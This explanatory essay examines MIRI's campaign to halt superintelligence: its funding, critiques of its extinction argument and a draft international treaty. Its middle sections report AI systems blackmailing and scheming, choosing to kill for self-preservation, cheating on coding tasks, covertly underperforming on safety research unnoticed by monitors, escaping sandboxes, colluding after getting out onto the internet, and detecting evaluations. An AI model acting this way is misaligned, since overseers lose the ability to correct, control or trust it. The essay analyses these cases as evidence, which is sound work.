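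Someone can support a halt without being nearly certain of disaster. One reader of the *TIME* article compared AI to a flight. If a safe flight has a value of 10 and dying has a value of -1,000, it is worth boarding only when the chance of survival is at least about 99%. The numbers are arbitrary, but with any similar ones, someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% could also support a halt. The institute could therefore have made the same demand with a weaker claim about the risk. It made the stronger claim because its leaders think extinction is the likely result, and Duleba's rule was to say what they believed. That is more honest, but it ties the case for a halt to a much stronger claim than it needs.

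Critics also doubted whether researchers could do politics. One staff member dissented in a footnote to the January strategy, arguing that research was still the institute's greater strength in the long run. This person wanted technical work that would support regulation, such as safety standards, and expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by influencing AI companies than by hoping for strong laws. Duleba, who had managed engineers at Google and then worked as a relationship counsellor, wrote that the institute had chosen its tone deliberately and was not naive about politics, but admitted that it was new to the work and very likely making mistakes.

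Its first year gave the critics some support. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* says the new website missed its launch dates and some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published. Senior staff knew how clever technical people misunderstand the argument, while the new writers had experience teaching ordinary audiences, and each group often doubted the other's approach would work. Duleba considered this a major obstacle to finishing anything. She stepped back from managing the team at the end of the year to work with Yudkowsky. The institute's charitable status was also a handicap, because American law limits how much a charity can lobby.

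People also disagreed about whom the institute should try to persuade. One critic wanted it to debate well-informed sceptics, since officials would consult them too, and thought that if it could not win over its friends, it had little chance with its opponents. Another reader thought it should give priority to curious newcomers in government, whose questions are quite different. Duleba did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts and did not think she had to. She may be right about starting a political movement, but failing to convince them would be a problem at any hearing where the AI companies could bring their own expert witnesses.

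### Who would pay for it?

The institute could afford to change direction because of large gifts it had received in 2020 and 2021. It had not held a fundraiser since 2019, and it dropped plans for one in 2024 because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. It still had $16 million, enough for just over two years. But MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research in 2019 would fund a political campaign.

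MIRI tried to raise $6 million in December 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making body, had promised to match the first $1.6 million. The fundraiser had brought in $514,853 by Christmas Eve, and it brought in $582,427 on New Year's Eve alone. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, which the match raised to $3.4 million. This was the institute's most successful fundraiser, but it reached only 57% of the goal. More than half of the donors were new, though returning donors gave 62% of the money.

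In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's goal, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together, the two gifts were almost four times what the whole fundraiser had brought in. Moskovitz had long been the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the institute's mathematical research while doubting the value of that research. With these gifts, the institute had roughly tripled its reserves.

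## Does the case against building superintelligence now hold up?

The campaign that these donors are paying for rests on one argument. MIRI sets it out in *The Problem*, and Yudkowsky and Soares make it at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September 2025. It has four premises:

1. People grow AI systems by training them, and do not design what goes on inside.
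2. Training gives an AI goals that nobody chose.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would have a reason to get rid of humanity, and would be able to.
4. People get only one try, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not intervene.

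Yudkowsky's worry in the 2000s was slightly different. He expected programmers to leave something out of the AI's goal, and the AI to carry out the faulty goal exactly as written. MIRI now calls choosing a goal "outer alignment" and considers it a lesser problem than "inner alignment", which means getting any particular goal into an AI. MIRI thinks developers are so far from being able to do this that they could not even give an AI the kind of faulty goal Yudkowsky worried about.

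For the conclusion to be more than 90% likely, every premise must be very likely. If the first is certain and each of the other three has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 51% chance. To reach 90%, each of those three needs about a 97% chance. Several of the book's better critics accept that a superintelligence might kill everyone, and mainly object to this confidence.

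### Unknown goals and bad goals

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, since nobody can predict what a trained network will do by reading the numbers in it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but cannot tell from its DNA how it will behave.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, accepts this but doubts that it supports the book's conclusion. Her review, *More Was Possible*, points out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically while it improved itself. If a superintelligence would be dangerous however people built it, then how they build today's systems doesn't matter. If the method does matter, Collier would expect the conclusion to have changed at least a little when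 the technology did. She accuses the book of using facts about current AI where they help its case and retreating to pure reasoning where they don't.

The case against building superintelligence can still hold up without its original reason, because the opacity of neural networks is a better reason, one that anybody can check. But people who lose their original reason for a belief should usually become less sure of it for a while, and Yudkowsky has only become more pessimistic.

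Opacity also shows only that people do not know an AI's goals. Nobody can read a person's goals from their brain either, yet most people are not murderers. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution to argue that an AI's unknown goals would be bad.

### The evolution analogy

Natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, and it produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. For their ancestors, a sweet or fatty taste was a good guide to nourishing food. An animal that wanted sweetness would have eaten much the same things as one that wanted nourishment, so selection could not favour one over the other. Later, people learned to make sweets, which satisfy the desire for sweetness but provide little nourishment.

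Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same from training. If engineers reward an AI for being helpful and honest, it will acquire whatever drives produced that behaviour during training. With more power and new options, it would satisfy those drives in ways nobody foresaw. MIRI grants that gradient descent is much less random than natural selection, but thinks both tend to find simple solutions that are just good enough and then build on them.

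The most detailed attack on this comparison is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and they begin by saying their critics expect automating work to destroy the world.

Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection can only change genes. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the brain has about a hundred trillion connections. The genome also contains nothing that a person learns in life. Selection therefore influences what people want only indirectly, like an engineer who can adjust the program that trains a network but never the network itself. Gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. They think it is more like the learning inside one brain, which is fairly predictable. A child who grows up where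 everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

They are right about precision, and this weakens the analogy a good deal. But gradient descent still adjusts the network based only on its outputs. If two sets of goals lead to the same outputs on every training example, the scoring doesn't favour the better set. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2006 with his example of the smiles. The moneylending example is also less reassuring than it looks, because merchants in medieval Europe grew up with that rule and many of them worked out contracts that paid interest under another name. And a child starts with a human brain, which is good at absorbing the morals of the people around it.

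AI companies have already run into a small version of the sweets problem. They train their chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers. People usually rate good answers highly, but they also like flattery, and one update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic.

Jakub Kraus raises a different objection in a review for the legal site Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). He observes that no engineer supervised evolution, so nobody could pause it, check its progress and add a test. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point in his own review of the book. AI developers can put unfamiliar situations into training, he argued, whereas evolution could not show early humans a supermarket and breed from the ones who walked past the sweets. MacAskill also complained that the book moves too quickly from an AI whose goals are not exactly right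 to an AI that wants to take over the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a real opportunity to take over is the one situation developers cannot include in training. That answer is only as good as their premise that there is only one try.

Evolution is also a single case, and it did not fail completely, since most people still want children and love the ones they have. It proves that a powerful selection process can produce a mind with goals other than the one it selected for, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens or how far off the goals will be. The authors write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and one example is not enough evidence for such a strong claim.

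### Strange motives and familiar ones

In an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour as evidence that AI systems have alien drives. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, several companies' models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT flattered users, and chatbots drove users to delusion or suicide.

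Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is not alien, since Hitler was a person, and that it is rare. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. Collier likewise sees nothing incomprehensible in "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and then flew into a jealous rage.

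The critics have the stronger argument about the word "alien". A reader of the Mechanize essay replied that whether AI is alien hardly matters, because one human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. That is true, but it leads to a different forecast, because a tyrant with human motives would want some people alive as subjects, admirers and rivals to humiliate. The claim that everyone would die depends on the AI's motives being strange enough to have no place for people.

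A better case than any of the six came in November 2026. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when staff presented the work as research on making AI more capable, but about 10% when presented as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

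This fits the second premise closely, because nobody at OpenAI chose this goal for the model, and the model pursued it secretly. But the drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work, which sometimes involved teaching models to evade monitors, and a human researcher with the same doubts might hold back too. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right.

The result also bears on what Kraus considers perhaps the most important reason for optimism, that people could use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object, much as Yudkowsky did to Christiano, that people could neither trust such an AI nor check its solutions. GPT-6 Astra is far from superintelligent, but it already did more than a third less of some safety work while its developer's monitors mostly failed to detect this. Staff did catch it, though, and could measure how much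 it was holding back by comparing matched tasks.

### Knowing what people value, and caring about it

Language models turned out to understand human values far better than many people had expected. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued that this should have changed the institute's mind. In its older writings, the institute often described the difficulty as one of specifying what people value. A powerful machine asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building may throw her out of a window, because nobody can write down everything they care about. But GPT-4 could judge how good a described outcome was about as well as most people can. Developers could use a model like that to score outcomes instead of writing down what people value. Barnett thought this solved much of a problem that the institute had treated as very hard.

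Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that they had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people. They thought the hard part was making it care. The record supports them on this, since Yudkowsky had said the same to Hibbard in their dispute about smiles. MIRI still makes this distinction, saying that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values.

Barnett's claim, however, was about having a usable scoring rule, and he was careful not to accuse the institute of saying that AI would fail to understand people. The record supports his claim. By 2017 the institute had made little progress on how an AI could learn what to value. Language models then brought a great deal of progress on this, which should have made the institute somewhat more hopeful, even if it thought other parts of the problem were harder.

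How much this improves the outlook depends on what happens when a powerful AI tries to get a high score. A model that judges ordinary outcomes well may still give high scores to bizarre outcomes that no one has considered, and a superintelligence would be good at finding them. Developers would also still have to train the AI to pursue the score, and by the second premise it might end up pursuing something else.

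MIRI illustrates the gap between behaviour and values with a tiger. A trainer who teaches a tiger not to eat him has taught it to connect certain acts with certain results, but has not made it want him to live. If he forgets to feed it, it may eat him anyway. Unlike a tiger, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people explain why they care about one another, so developers have more to work with than an animal trainer does. That doesn't settle whether the model has taken on those values or has only learned how people who hold them behave. The difference hardly matters for most purposes today, but it would matter a great deal if the AI became able to do as it liked.

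### Would it win?

MIRI asks readers to think of a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than people. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would not speed up nearly as much. But engineers who design space probes cannot run many tests, so they plan carefully and run simulations, and a fast enough mind could prepare for every experiment that way.

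If the AI is far better than people at everything, including science and war, it is hard to see how people could beat it. Kraus's doubts are more convincing about an AI that is only moderately better than people, which would presumably come first. Such an AI might struggle to invent the self-replicating microscopic factories that appear in the book. Developers could guard their models more closely, laboratories could make it harder for an AI to order a virus, and cheap AI systems could check everything a stronger one writes for signs of plotting. By then there might also be billions of other capable AIs that did not want any one of them to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to steer those AIs either, and that they might make a deal that leaves people out.

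An AI able to win would also need a reason to fight. According to the old argument about instrumental convergence, almost any goal would give it one. Some economists' reasoning suggests otherwise, since even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people stopped trading with horses after the car arrived and killed the surplus horses for glue, and that a horse's survival then depended on how much people liked horses.

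But people do like horses, and millions of horses are still alive. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that had spread through the solar system would give up very little by sparing humanity, and would have to care about people only slightly to do it. The authors think even that is too much to hope for. In the book they compare it to expecting humans to make sure their houses always contain a prime number of stones. The comparison is fair if an AI's goals are as remote from human ones as they believe, but not if training on human writing leaves the AI with even a weak concern for people. A weak concern might still preserve humanity without leaving it free.

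Three chapters of the book tell the story of an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. When Sable finishes training, it can settle the Riemann hypothesis. Kraus found the world around it unbelievable because the company does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and a plague goes on for years without anyone suspecting an AI.

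In mathematics, at least, real AI has now caught up with the start of the story, since people used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Real AI companies test their models far more than the fictional company that built Sable does. This did not prevent a serious failure in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and some of them broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and in August it became clear that the incident was much worse than OpenAI had first implied.

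In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the agents' communication and selflessness towards one another scared him most, and that he now worried more about humans losing a conflict with machines. Kraus had hoped that large numbers of AIs would keep one another in check, but these agents cooperated against the wishes of the company that ran them. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that AIs would collude, but much weaker evidence that AIs would win, since people found these agents and shut them down.

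### Is there only one try?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the central difficulty is a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop engineers from changing its goals, so they can experiment on it. After the gap, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but those methods have to work after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, whose faults often show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it to repair it.

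In one sense this is true by definition. If AI keeps improving, there will be a first AI that could defeat humanity, and humanity could not learn from a mistake that wiped it out. People disagree about how much humanity can learn before then.

Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between the two sides. They point out that Microsoft would be hard for anybody to shut down, yet it could not conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle ground, able to resist people in some circumstances but not in others, and they expect people to see things go wrong and fix them. If parents used genetic engineering to have slightly cleverer children in each generation, their descendants might eventually be able to overpower everyone else, but nobody would say that humanity had only one try at making the technology safe.

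Collier thinks the premise depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book mentions in two sentences of its introduction and never defends. If progress is continuous, even if fast, people get more than one attempt. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not need a sudden jump.

Some invented numbers can help us judge who is right. Suppose that methods which work on today's AI would have a 50% chance of failing disastrously on a vastly more capable one. Suppose instead that AI reaches the same ability in ten steps, and engineers improve their methods after each. If the risk at each step falls to 1%, the total risk is about 10%, but if it falls only to 5%, the total is still about 40%. So gradual progress helps a great deal only if each step teaches the engineers something about the next.

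The authors think it won't because an AI could deceive people. They compare the situation to enslaving baby dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly makes little difference, because once they are mature they will act together to kill their masters. Similarly, a patient AI with bad goals would behave well at every step until the last. MIRI makes the same point about a candidate for high office, arguing that nobody could learn whether he would abuse power by giving him some in a board game while he knew they were watching.

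Yudkowsky is therefore right that his argument can work without a sudden jump, provided that AIs with bad goals hide them well from the beginning, but that is a lot to assume. MIRI says that the first AIs to plot against their testers are bad at it, and complains that people then conclude the behaviour is harmless. If early plotters are clumsy, slow progress will expose some of them, and engineers will have real cases to study. To be nearly certain of disaster, one has to think either that this period will be very short or that people will waste it. Collier is right that the book does not establish that the period will be very short. Soares has long believed that people will waste it, because of how governments behaved after Covid.

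Other readers have tried to say how much the gap matters. A commenter on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that the two sides differ but says they might be alike in the relevant ways, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* thinks that three years of working with AIs of roughly human ability would make a takeover look three times less likely. An estimate of 90% would then fall to 30%, which is still an enormous risk.

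The best recent support for learning step by step comes from Anthropic, which saw a dangerous behavior and reduced it by more than nine tenths within a few models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports tests in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, which the company had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

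Unfortunately, the models have also become better at spotting tests. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This was a different test from Anthropic's, but if the same proportion held in the sandbox, only forty of a thousand trials would show what the model does when it hasn't considered that it might be in a test. At a failure rate of 3%, the researchers would expect about one failure in those forty, far too few to tell whether the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking.

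An AI that flags a situation as a possible test is not necessarily pretending, just as a person who notices a security camera may be honest anyway. But the 3.1% figure would be much more reassuring if the model had not detected that researchers were testing it. The board game problem already arises in AI systems that are not superintelligent.

The summer's incident is also evidence for both sides. The agents acted before they could win, as one would expect of AIs in the middle ground that Barnett and colleagues describe. People now have a large, well-documented failure to learn from. But it was not a test, and OpenAI learned of the danger by letting the failure happen.

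### Could anything count against the theory?

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation could prove the institute wrong. They argue that millions of people use AI every day, in situations that appeared nowhere in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour tells people very little, because the developers kept training the model until it was friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office. No amount of kindness could prove that he isn't, but nobody should believe that he is without specific evidence.

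The cookie example is weaker than it seems. People trust a co-worker because they know a lot about humans, including that very few are poisoners, and nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligences. Some readers of the essay also objected that demanding experiments is unreasonable when the danger appears only in very capable systems. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a cleverer AI could presumably think of it too. But this shows only that deception is possible, not how likely it is.

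Yudkowsky and Soares do have a problem with consistency. An observation can support a theory only if its absence would count against that theory, a rule Yudkowsky explained to his readers in 2007. Suppose someone gives a theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks a certain kind of bad behaviour has an 80% chance of appearing if the theory is true and 40% if it is false. Seeing the behaviour should raise their confidence in the theory to 67%, and not seeing it should lower their confidence to 25%. If blackmail and cheating are evidence that models have alien drives, then models blackmailing and cheating less often is evidence against such drives. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that this evidence is weak because developers train for good behaviour, but they cannot dismiss it entirely.

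Parts of the institute's outlook could always have been proved wrong, and some have been. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, and Collier notes that AI has spent years in between. Yudkowsky has also admitted that he was wrong to doubt neural networks. But the predictions in the older texts are not always clear. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one reader complains that people now describe the sudden jump as something the institute had merely not ruled out. Another replies that Yudkowsky was openly undecided about speed in his 2008 chapter, although he focused on the fastest case.

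The central prediction, about what a superintelligence would do, remains untested. Its opposite has the same defect, because nobody can show that today's methods would hold for a superintelligence without building one. But some observations short of that would favour one side:

| What researchers could observe | If the institute is right | If its critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour when a model does not suspect a test | Stays common, or grows as models improve | Falls about as fast as in ordinary tests |
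| A safety method that worked on one model, used on a much stronger one | Fails in some new way that monitors miss | Works after small repairs |
| A model that believes it has a real chance to gain power and not get caught | Often takes it | Nearly always leaves it alone |
| What drives a model's good behaviour, if researchers learn to read its network | Something that only resembles concern for people | Roughly the values its developers trained for |

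On the second row, GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance supports the institute, because the problem was new in the stronger model, it grew during training and the monitors mostly missed it. Anthropic's sandbox results support the critics. The first row would be the most useful, but researchers are losing the ability to fill it in because the models so often consider that they might be in a test. To fill in the third, researchers would have to convince a model that it had a chance it didn't really have, which gets harder as models improve. The agents that got out in the summer did have real chances and took some of them, but nobody can work out a general rate from what happened at one company.

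### A year later

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They gave away 1,000 copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Their account of the year starts with agents that could program for hours unaided, then covers Anthropic's Mythos model, which they say turned out to hack as well as a nation state, and OpenAI's runaway agents. They stress how long the public waited to hear about these, and how much worse the truth was than the first announcement. Judging by the title, they think the year brought the world closer to the outcome they had predicted.

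The year's events brought AI much nearer to superintelligence and made the book's picture of careless companies and scheming machines more plausible. They gave less support to its claim that everyone would die. The argument leads to extinction, rather than a lesser disaster, only if an AI's goals would leave no room for people. That is the hardest part of the argument to support, and none of the year's events shows that it is true.

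Some readers have changed their minds anyway. One describes in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* being "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book and drifting towards more moderate views before the summer's events made the danger feel real.

Researchers who take the danger seriously still give widely different odds. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two other researchers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Buck Shlegeris sees perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI will have made normal life impossible for his audience, by killing or enslaving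 them or through a war or a released bioweapon.

These numbers measure different things. Shlegeris's estimate includes disasters that many people would survive, while MIRI's figure of over 90% has no deadline and applies only if governments do nothing. Even so, Hubinger and Shlegeris are clearly less sure of extinction than MIRI is, but their estimates would be alarming for any other technology.

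Christiano had criticised Yudkowsky's certainty, but in November 2026 he said that AI was about to advance very rapidly and might be able to take over within six to twelve months (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). He now wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

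## What halt does it propose, and could it work?

Christiano wants AI developers to pause, but MIRI wants governments to stop them worldwide for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe. MIRI believes that a sufficiently aggressive policy could still prevent catastrophe. Its Technical Governance Team worked out the details in two 2025 papers, a research agenda in May and a draft international agreement in November.

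### An off switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, and rate the dangers of each. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

| Scenario | AI escapes control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments build an off switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
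| The US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies compete under light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold back one another's AI by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The off switch is the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" that governments would need to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. For instance, they would have to know where the chips are and be able to check what they are doing. Governments could build this infrastructure without deciding to use it or agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Even an official who worries only about terrorists would have a reason to want it. Barnett and Scher saw too little political support for a halt in 2025, so they mainly asked that humanity keep the option open.

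Their ratings are their own judgements, and the "low" for war assumes that the major countries cooperate. If one of those countries refused and the others threatened its data centres, the halt would look much like the sabotage scenario, which they rate "high" for war. That scenario resembles "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

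### What countries would agree to

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty with fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and other countries would join.

The main limits apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10²², anyone could train a model without permission. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as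 medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but they chose to limit how much computing goes into it because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Countries would also have to register every group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward, which looks feasible because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

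### Two years for sixteen chips

The largest cluster that could stay unregistered has sixteen H100 chips. Each chip can do 989 trillion operations a second in the standard number format. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheater would double that speed by using a less precise format but would use only half of the chips' capacity, so the two effects cancel out. Sixteen chips would then do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and take 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years, to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations.

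The cap is low by the standards of current AI. Developers seldom publish the training compute of their leading models, but DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the cap. Sixteen chips would need eight years to do that much computing. The largest data centres have more than 100,000 H100s or their equivalent. A cluster of that size would pass the cap in less than three hours, and training a model on it for a hundred days would use about 850 times the computing allowed. The leading companies would therefore have to stop training new general models.

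The same sum explains the timetable for finding the chips:

| H100s in the cluster | Time it needs to reach the cap | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Authorities would find most clusters at about the time those clusters became able to break the rule. The treaty's text is stricter. It gives countries only 120 days to register every cluster of more than sixteen chips, a deadline they evidently aren't expected to meet.

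The two-year figure also applies only to training a model from scratch. The limit for training an existing model further is ten times lower, so sixteen unregistered chips could pass it in about ten weeks. Many powerful models are already free to download, and no treaty could recall every copy.

### Why it restricts research

In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could control AI through hardware, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Better algorithms cause the same problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose that when the treaty starts, sixteen chips need two years to train some dangerous model. If research continued at the usual rate, after one year the same chips would need eight months, and after four years they would need nine days. Progress can also come all at once. The transformer,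 the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven.

For this reason the treaty would ban or closely monitor research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also cover research on better AI chips and on ways to train one model across many small, scattered clusters. People could still work on AI for particular uses, such as finding drugs or modelling the climate. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress. They point to a 1946 American law that made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had worked it out.

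Enforcing this would be much harder than finding data centres. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could interview those people, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers, working on an approach other than deep learning, might escape notice. This is probably the weakest part of the proposal, because the whole scheme depends on AI needing enormous amounts of computing, and a single new idea could remove that need.

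Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, when existing AI systems did not seem able to do much to bring about superintelligence just by running, so their treaty limits training but lets people go on using the models they have. AI systems have since taken over a growing share of AI research. Scher and colleagues had warned that once a model could do much of this research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive. An agreement signed today would probably need such controls. They would be difficult to write, because inspectors would have to distinguish a model that is improving a company's website from one that is improving AI.

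### Could a country cheat?

A very large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and heat. Inspectors might even visit aluminium smelters, which use a similar amount of power, to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. They could watch with cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the owner's declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between the chips. With the methods of 2025, chips training a model have to exchange far more data than chips only running one, so slow cables prevent training but still allow the chips to run models. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

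Hidden chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They hope insiders would report secret projects, so members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The Executive Council could also order an inspection of any suspicious site, and the country would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours.

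But the council can act only if all its members agree, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own secret data centre. The other would then have to rely on its spies and treat the veto as a sign of a violation. Arms-control agreements have often worked under similar conditions, because each side mostly needed to be confident of noticing a large violation in time. Intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of finding a secret project to build superintelligence, because it would need a great many chips and people, but a secret project to improve algorithms could be much smaller and so harder to find.

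### Countries that stay out

Members could not sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement without special permission, which would give those countries a reason to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort they could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Yudkowsky made the same demand in his *TIME* article, but the agreement adds rules. The attacker would have to announce its target, its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for changing the government.

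Any member could attack alone if it had credible evidence, and the council would review the attack afterwards. A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but only if it gave up or disabled its large chip clusters. Members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises Hendrycks and his co-authors for relying on threats of preventive war, and recommends mutual restraint and assurance instead. The institute's draft combines the two approaches. Scher and colleagues think spelling out the threat makes it less likely that anyone will have to carry it out. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but concede that precedents show only that governments will launch such strikes, not that the strikes work.

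Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the hardest case for this agreement is a nuclear power that cheats or leaves, above all China or the United States. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and also have them. People still consider the treaty a success because it kept the number of nuclear states low, but by the institute's reasoning, a single failure would defeat an agreement on superintelligence completely.

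### What the time is for

The agreement has no end date, but its authors don't intend it to last for ever. Their timetable has six stages, starting with joint declarations and hotlines between the United States and China, and the last is "Safe implementation of superintelligence". They suggest that countries might lift the limits once:

- researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, and agree on which methods work
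- governments can prevent people from misusing or stealing powerful AI
- a single, internationally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Every council member must consent to changes in the agreement, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt after the other thought it safe to resume development. This makes a reckless restart less likely, but it could also make the halt last longer than it should.

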